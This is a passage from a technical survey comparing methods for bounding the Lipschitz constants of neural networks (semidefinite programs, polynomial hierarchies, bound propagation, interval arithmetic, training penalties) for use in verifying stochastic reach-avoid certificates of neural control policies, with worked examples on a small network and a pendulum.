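| 80 inputs, 80 neurons | Hierarchy | 2.68 | 10 s | 1.86 |
| | LiPopt, degree 3 | 4.68 | 71 s | |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 | Hierarchy | 2.05 | 174 s | 0.62 |
| | LiPopt, degree 3 | 3.57 | 6 s | |
| 784 inputs, 500 neurons | Hierarchy | 14.56 | 3.4 h | 9.69 |
| | LiPopt, degree 3 | out of memory | | |

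The first two networks have random weights and no missing connections, and the third is a trained digit classifier. LiPopt did better on networks with few connections between neurons. With a second hidden layer, the hierarchy's bound was more than three times the largest gradient found by sampling. The bound may have been far from exact, although sampling can miss the steepest point.

The infinity-norm bounds from both methods are also valid in the 1-norm, though possibly loose. In the example, the polynomial's maximum for the infinity-norm is 5. The method would be simpler in the 1-norm because the extra variables for the norm disappear, which leaves $2d$ smaller problems, or four for the pendulum. In the example, the 1-norm result is 4, as the equation above shows for the positive direction of $x_1$.

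Even so, a control network is large for these methods. A policy with three hidden layers of 128 neurons has 384 slope variables, and the smallest useful linear program for one partial derivative has degree 3. Without sparsity, it would have about 76 million unknown coefficients.

### Which bound should a verifier compute?

The table compares the methods on the small network, whose exact 1-norm constant is 4. All the numbers follow from the formulas by hand.

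| Method | Norm | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer product | 2-norm | 9.62 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2-norm | 6.94 |
| Averaged activations | 2-norm | 5.93 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2-norm | 5.68 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, chordal version, ECLipsE | 2-norm | 4.12 |
| LiPopt, at high degree | infinity-norm | 5 |
| LipSDP or LiPopt for each input | 1-norm | 4 |
| Weighted norms with averaged activations | 1-norm | 4 |

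Every bound in the table is a valid 1-norm constant. The 1-norm formula takes little compute and does as well here as any of the optimisation methods, but a network with two hidden neurons is weak evidence about larger ones. For the random network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, weighted norms with averaged activations give about 400 and the 2-norm layer product gives about 140. ECLipsE-Fast never exceeds the layer product, so its bound for that network lies between 50 and 140. Computing this bound takes only a few operations on matrices with 128 rows, so a verifier can easily compute it alongside the 1-norm formula in every round and keep the smaller result.

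LipSDP is slower but still fast enough to use. Going by the timings above, it should take up to about 20 seconds for a network with 384 hidden neurons. Running it on two networks over four rounds would then add less than three minutes to a learner-verifier loop that may run for three hours. A method that needs hours for a single network, like the hierarchy on the digit classifier, is too slow for such a loop.

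Whether LipSDP is worth running for 20 seconds depends on the grid. If it lowers the bound on the certificate by a factor of 1.2, the grid needs about 30% fewer cells in two dimensions and about half as many in four. It isn't worth running for a two-dimensional system that verifies in a minute anyway, but it probably is for a four-dimensional system that would take hours to check.

The learner penalises large Lipschitz constants at every step of gradient descent, so running a solver each time would be too slow. It can use a bound that is fast to compute during training, while the verifier uses the tighter one.

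A verifier also shouldn't trust the solver's $\rho$ directly. Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers and stop at a tolerance, so the returned matrix may have a slightly positive eigenvalue. The multipliers offer a simple way to check. For one hidden layer, any non-negative diagonal $T$ for which $2T - A_2^\top A_2$ has only positive eigenvalues gives the valid bound

$$\rho = \left\|A_1^\top T\,(2T - A_2^\top A_2)^{-1}\,T A_1\right\|_2,$$

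and computing this norm with a small allowance for rounding takes far less time than solving the program.

The same formula allows multipliers to be reused when the learner has changed the weights only a little. Pauli and colleagues keep $T$ fixed during training and accept somewhat looser bounds. If the first output weight of the small network rises from 1 to 1.1, the old multipliers give a bound of 5.07, compared with an exact 2-norm constant of 4.54. A verifier could check the grid with such a bound first and run the full program only if the check fails.

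## Can local bounds or training replace a tight global bound?

A global constant bounds the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, so a verifier that uses one needs a margin for that slope in every cell, even where the networks are nearly flat. The verifier could instead bound the slope in each region separately. Another option is to train the networks so that their slopes stay small and simple bounds on them are close to exact.

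### One constant per region

On the box $[0.9, 1.1] \times [1.9, 2.1]$, the input to the first hidden neuron of the small example network ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, and the input to the second from 0.8 to 1.2. Both neurons are on throughout the box, so the gradient is always $(2, 1)$ and the local constant is 2, half the global constant of 4. Larger squares centered at $(1, 2)$ have the same constant up to a half-width of 0.5. Squares larger than that include inputs where only the first neuron is on, and the local constant rises to 4.

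A verifier needs the constants of its two networks on different regions. $L_\pi$ only has to hold on the cell, while $L_V$ has to hold on a box that contains every next state reachable from the cell under noise. For the pendulum, noise shifts the next velocity by at most 0.02 and the next angle by at most 0.011 in either direction, so this box can be small.

Local constants help most where the certificate is flat. At $p = 0.9$, the pendulum's certificate must have a slope of at least 30 somewhere between the initial and the unsafe states, but it can be much flatter near the target. It also falls by less per step there, so a margin based on the slope of 30 could easily exceed the decrease.

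Badings and colleagues get a local constant without any per-cell computation. They train a network $W$ and use $V = e^W$ as the certificate. The slope of the exponential function equals its value, so $V$ changes slowly where it is small. If $K$ is the closed-loop constant of $W$, moving from a grid point to another state in its cell multiplies the expected next value of $V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$.

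Suppose $p = 0.9999$, $\tau K = 0.02$, and $W$ is at least 5 throughout a cell, so $V$ is at least $e^5 \approx 148.4$. The check then requires an expected next value below $e^{4.98} \approx 145.5$. A global constant for $V$ would have to cover its slopes at values up to the threshold of 10,000, which gives a margin of $0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 200$. This is more than 148.4, so the check could never pass. The mesh would have to be more than 60 times finer for the global constant to give the same requirement of 145.5.

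### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

Inside the networks, the slope has no such simple formula. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Jacobian over a box of inputs. The method first bounds the input to each neuron and uses these bounds to classify the neuron as always on, always off or undecided. It then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.

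At an undecided neuron, the chain rule multiplies an entry $y$ of the Jacobian by a slope between 0 and 1. If $y$ is positive, the product is between 0 and $y$. If $y$ is negative, it is between $y$ and 0. Suppose that $y$ itself is only known to be between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two straight lines:

$$\frac{y - 1.5}{2} \;\le\; s\,y \;\le\; \frac{y + 1.5}{2}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

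At $y = 0$, this gives a range from $-0.75$ to $0.75$. The older method RecurJac uses the range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ for every $y$. Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines give tighter bounds. Since the bounds are linear in $y$, their method can substitute the bounds of one layer into those of the next until only the known weights of the last layer remain. With a single hidden layer, $y$ is one of those weights, so the lines offer no advantage over plain intervals.

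If time allows, the method also splits cases, as LipBaB does. It starts with the undecided neuron whose split is likely to tighten the bound most.

The experiments measure inputs and outputs in the infinity-norm. The table shows results for fully connected networks with 16 inputs, on a small box around one input:

| Method | Bound, width 64 | Time | Bound, width 128 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
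| Layer product | 33.0 | under 0.1 s | 49.4 | under 0.1 s |
| LipBaB | 30.6 | 63 s | 73.7 | 61 s |
| RecurJac | 20.3 | 17 s | 47.2 | 17 s |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 17.5 | 6 s | 35.7 | 7 s |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 16.3 | 14 s | 28.7 | 60 s |

After 1,000 seconds, the mixed-integer method LipMIP had only reached bounds of 103 and 457, which are looser than the layer product. It did finish on a network of width 32, where the exact constant was 12.13 and the new method gave 12.28 without splitting. On a digit classifier, the layer product averaged 3,257 over 100 images, while the new method averaged 688 in 5 seconds and 397 in 52 seconds with splitting.

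The method would be simpler in the 1-norm. It already computes lower and upper bounds on every partial derivative, and for a network with a single output, the largest absolute value among these bounds is a Lipschitz constant in that norm.

The signs of these limits are also useful. Shi and colleagues use them to prove, for 40% of the people they test, that a network's confidence in a high income rises with age. In a closed loop, signs can capture the cancellation between policy and dynamics that the product of constants misses. Suppose that near the upright position, the slope of the pendulum's policy along the angle axis is between $-0.12$ and $-0.08$. A unit of tilt changes the next velocity by about 0.75 through gravity and by 8 times the policy's slope through the torque. The total is between $-0.21$ and $0.11$, whereas the bound without signs is $0.75 + 0.96 = 1.71$.

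### Can a verifier afford this in every cell?

At 5 seconds per region, a grid of 64,000 cells would take almost four days in every round of the learner-verifier loop. A graphics card could process many cells at once, but the published timings don't show how much time that would save.

A version that takes less computation uses plain interval arithmetic for the Jacobian, like the first step of LipBaB. It needs one forward pass to find the undecided neurons and one backward pass to bound the derivatives. Each pass uses every weight twice, so together they take about as much computation as four network evaluations. The verifier already evaluates the certificate once per noise cell at each grid point, so the added computation would be manageable.

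Plain intervals are loose when many neurons are undecided, but few neurons are undecided in a small cell. With two state variables, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, which crosses at most 199 cells of a $100 \times 100$ grid. With 128 such neurons, an average cell therefore has at most 2.6 undecided first-layer neurons. In later layers, the switching lines bend and the bounds on the neurons' inputs are less accurate, so more neurons may be undecided.

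*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* similarly distinguishes large domains, where bound propagation becomes uninformative, from sufficiently small regions, where an algorithm can compute the constant to any accuracy in polynomial time. A verifier could therefore start with the global constant on a coarse grid and compute local constants only for cells that fail the check.

Semidefinite methods can also use local information. For example, ECLipsE-Gen-Local can use tighter slope limits for a neuron that is always on or always off throughout a region.

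### Interval bound propagation, step by step

The verifier can also skip slopes and bound the network's output directly. Interval bound propagation describes a box by its centre $c$ and its half-widths $r$. An affine layer turns them into

$$c' = Ac + b, \qquad r' = |A|\,r,$$

where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. An activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, then acts on both ends of each interval.

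The box from above has centre $(1, 2)$ and half-widths $(0.1, 0.1)$. After the first matrix, the centre is $(2, 1)$ and the half-widths are $(0.5, 0.2)$. The two hidden neurons are therefore in $[1.5, 2.5]$ and $[0.8, 1.2]$, and ReLU changes neither interval. After the second matrix, the centre is $2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 4$ and the half-width is $0.5 + 2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.9$, so the output is in $[3.1, 4.9]$.

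The true range is $[3.7, 4.3]$. The method loses accuracy because it treats the hidden neurons as independent. The first neuron reaches 2.5 only at $(1.1, 1.9)$ and the second reaches 1.2 only at $(0.9, 2.1)$, but the bound adds both maxima.

A Lipschitz bound takes the value at the centre, 4, and adds or subtracts the Lipschitz constant times the 1-norm distance to a corner, 0.2. The global constant, also 4, gives $4 \pm 0.8$, which is slightly tighter than the interval bound. The layer product of 10 gives $4 \pm 2$. On the box $[0.9, 1.1] \times [-0.1, 0.1]$, where the second neuron is always off, interval bound propagation gives the exact range, $[3.5, 4.5]$, while the global constant still gives $4 \pm 0.8$.

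This comparison extends to other networks whose activations have slopes between 0 and 1. Such an activation never increases the distance from the value at the centre of an interval to either end, so the output bounds are no further from the output at the centre than the path sums give. Path sums never require a larger margin than weighted norms, so intervals are always at least as good as weighted norms alone, though averaged activations can sometimes do better than intervals.

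Verifiers therefore use intervals rather than Lipschitz constants for the initial and safety conditions, which only compare the range of $V$ with a fixed number. If the box around $(1, 2)$ were unsafe and the small network were the certificate, the interval's lower end, 3.1, would prove the safety condition for any $p$ up to 0.67. The learner can also leave a wide margin by pushing $V$ well below 1 on the initial set and well above the threshold on the unsafe set.

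### What would the expected decrease condition need?

Checking the expected decrease condition requires first propagating the box through the policy and the dynamics, and plain interval arithmetic does not track that both take the same state as input.

For small angles and without noise, the policy from the earlier example, $u = -0.1\theta - 0.1v$, gives the pendulum a next velocity of $0.1v - 0.05\theta$. In a square cell of half-width $h$ around the upright position, this stays within $0.15h$ of zero. Interval arithmetic first bounds the torque by $\pm 0.2h$, then adds $0.9h$ from the velocity, $0.75h$ from gravity and $8 \cdot 0.2h$ from the torque. The resulting bound on the next velocity is $\pm 3.25h$, about 22 times too wide.

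With the angle included, the intervals bound the total change in the next state by $4.4h$. The Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy give a bound of $5.3h$, so even plain intervals are tighter here, but neither method accounts for the cancellation.

Linear bounds can recover it. Between angles of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the sine lies between the chord through its end points and the tangent at the midpoint, which are at most about 0.0002 apart. A verifier can then treat the sine as about 0.99 times the angle and subtract the policy's reaction to the same angle. According to Badings and colleagues, checking expected decrease with interval bound propagation alone would require piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on the dynamics, but they did not test this.

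Neustroev and colleagues do drop the Lipschitz margin, but for systems in continuous time. Such a system has no next state. Its certificate has to satisfy a condition on the expected rate of change:

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} + \frac12 \sum_i g_i(x)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x_i^2} < 0,$$

where $f_i$ is the average speed of coordinate $i$ under the policy and $g_i$ the strength of its noise. Everything in this expression refers to the current state, so the verifier only has to enclose it on one cell at a time. The certificate needs second derivatives, which rules out ReLU, and the authors use tanh and softplus instead.

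They report that their bounds on the rate of change are much looser than those on $V$, so the verifier often has to split cells, up to a maximum depth.

Neustroev and colleagues ran their method on a laptop, five times for each system. For a pendulum with a neural network policy, each verification took 15 seconds on average, and the training loop needed about three. For a second system with two state variables, each verification took 21 seconds on average, and the loop needed about 11. They knew of no earlier method for this problem and compared theirs with no other, so we can't tell from these times whether intervals outperform Lipschitz constants. They still penalise the layer product in the infinity-norm during training, because smaller weights make the interval bounds tighter.

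### Penalising the layer product

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* adds a similar penalty to its loss for each of the two networks:

$$\lambda \max\big(\|A_1\|_1\,\|A_2\|_1 \cdots \|A_n\|_1 - L_{\max},\; 0\big).$$

The penalty is zero until the layer product exceeds the threshold $L_{\max}$. Its purpose is to let the verifier use a coarser grid.

Because the layer product is loose, the penalty can apply to a network whose true slope is acceptable. With $L_{\max} = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the small network has a penalty of $10 - 5 = 5$ because its layer product is 10, although its exact constant is 4, which is within the limit. Halving the output weights removes the penalty but also reduces the exact constant to 2.

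Too low a threshold can rule out every useful policy. Near the upright position, a unit of tilt adds 0.75 to the pendulum's next velocity, and a unit of torque changes it by 8. A smooth policy therefore needs a slope of more than $0.75/8 \approx 0.094$ along the angle axis to hold the pendulum upright. If the layer product is ten times the exact constant, a threshold of 0.5 on the product limits the slope to 0.05, so no smooth policy that can hold the pendulum upright passes. The same threshold on the exact constant would allow slopes up to 0.5.

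A tighter bound makes a better penalty. For the small network with a threshold of 5, weighted norms give a penalty of $6 - 5 = 1$, and combining them with averaged activations reduces the penalty to zero.

Like the Lipschitz penalty, the decrease term in the loss lowers the constants. It contains the margin $\tau K$, so gradient descent reduces $K$ whenever a sampled state fails the decrease condition. This may explain why verification can succeed without a Lipschitz penalty in the initial training.

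Badings and colleagues used their loop to adjust policies from four standard reinforcement learning algorithms that don't limit the Lipschitz constant. On the linear system at $p = 0.999999$, verification with one group of settings took 55 to 180 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds for policies initially trained with a penalty. On the pendulum, those settings often failed, but others worked for all the policies, taking 334 to 708 seconds on average, compared with 137 seconds for policies initially trained with the penalty. The algorithms and settings also differ, so the penalty may explain only part of the gap.

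### Can training make the product tight?

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* argues that the product of layer norms is a good bound if the network is built and trained for it. The paper works in the 2-norm. It acknowledges that others have found the product to be at least 100 times too large for ordinary networks, and it attributes this to several causes.

The product of the layers' norms does not account for dead neurons. If a network computes $y = \max(0, 1000x)$ and then $\max(0, -1000y)$, the output is always zero, but the product is a million. The product also leaves out biases, which kept the two neurons of the dead-zone controller from being on together. Changing only a network's biases can move its exact constant between zero and a value of the same order as the product.

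A third cause is scaling. In the small network, halving the weights into the first hidden neuron and doubling its output weight leaves the function unchanged but lowers the 1-norm product from 10 to 6, the bound that weighted norms give.

The paper tests such rescaling on a three-layer digit classifier. An optimiser that searched for the best scaling reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes, so rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. In the 1-norm, no search is needed because Algorithm 1 of Badings and colleagues finds the best scaling in a single pass.

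The last cause is that successive matrices can stretch and shrink the same directions. For example, a deep network without activations whose matrices multiply to the identity has an exact constant of 1. The multiplicative-bound paper proves that the product is also 1 if and only if no matrix stretches some directions more than others. Minimising the product therefore makes it exact without changing the function. Large networks can usually represent the same function in many ways, so the paper argues by analogy that a penalty should have a similar effect on them, but it does not prove this for networks with activations.

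To deal with dead neurons and biases, the paper replaces each activation with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$. The slopes of the pair are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, whose squares always add to 1, so a small change in $x$ keeps its 2-norm length and no neuron can die. Since $\sin(x + b)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, the weights can replace the biases.

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\mu$ times the product. At intervals, it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current product to the target, so $\mu$ grows while the product is above the target and shrinks while it is below.

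On handwritten digits, this combination reached the lowest training loss at seven of ten limits between 10 and 100, ahead of four architectures that guarantee their Lipschitz bounds by design. Another architecture did better at the three strictest limits. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty did well at loose limits, but at the limit of 10 its loss was 11 times that of the best method. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences in training loss mattered little for classification. The comparison measures how well each network fits the data under a certified limit, so it is only indirect evidence that the product is close to the exact constant.

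The experiments don't include control policies, and parts of the argument are weaker in the 1-norm. In that norm, a cosine and sine pair can lengthen a change by a factor of $|\sin x| + |\cos x|$, which reaches $\sqrt2$, so three such layers can multiply the bound by up to 2.8. There are also fewer ways to make the product exact. A square matrix can rotate its input without changing any length in the 2-norm, but Kuang and Lin point out that only matrices that reorder coordinates and flip their signs preserve all lengths in the 1-norm.

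### Networks built for the 1-norm

Kuang and Lin use activations that suit the 1-norm. Each neuron has several outputs, and the absolute values of their slopes add up to 1 almost everywhere. One example is the pair

$$\big(\max(0, x),\; \max(0, -x)\big),$$

in which one output always responds while the other stays at zero. Another is the smooth pair $\tfrac12(x + \sin x)$ and $\tfrac12(x - \sin x)$, whose slopes are $\tfrac12(1 + \cos x)$ and $\tfrac12(1 - \cos x)$. The absolute value also qualifies, with a single output whose slope is $1$ or $-1$.

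Such an activation preserves the 1-norm of every small change, so the layer product no longer includes changes that the activation has suppressed. The product can still be loose because of the weights. For example, a network that computes $|x| - |x|$ has a layer product of 2 but an exact Lipschitz constant of 0.

Dividing any network's output by the layer product and multiplying it by a chosen limit keeps the network's Lipschitz constant within that limit. Training can then use ordinary gradient descent with no penalty, since every choice of weights satisfies the limit. But if the layer product is a loose bound, the scaling lowers the constant more than necessary. Scaling the small ReLU network to a limit of 4 lowers its exact constant from 4 to 1.6, even though it already met the limit. Activations that preserve length lessen this excess reduction.

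Kuang and Lin use their networks to learn dynamics in continuous time. They want any two trajectories to stay at least as close together as they started. They prove that in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, a Lipschitz continuous system has this property exactly when it has the form

$$\dot{x} = -\gamma x + \phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\gamma$. They represent $\phi$ by a neural network and set $\gamma$ to its layer product. If the product is too large, the model pulls trajectories together more strongly than necessary.

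They tested the method on two small problems. In the 1-norm, they fitted a flow in the plane to 20 pairs of start and end points. In the infinity-norm, they used 100 such pairs to learn a model of four people influencing each other's opinions. The model reproduced the way opinions converge. Neither test involved a control policy or a certificate, but the network $\phi$ could serve as either because both need only a valid Lipschitz bound.

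The guarantee about trajectories limits what the full model can represent. For linear systems with two state variables, Kuang and Lin show that it requires the decay rate of any oscillation to be at least its angular frequency, even with a weighted norm of one's choice. A hanging pendulum with light friction doesn't meet this requirement, because it swings many times before it comes to rest.
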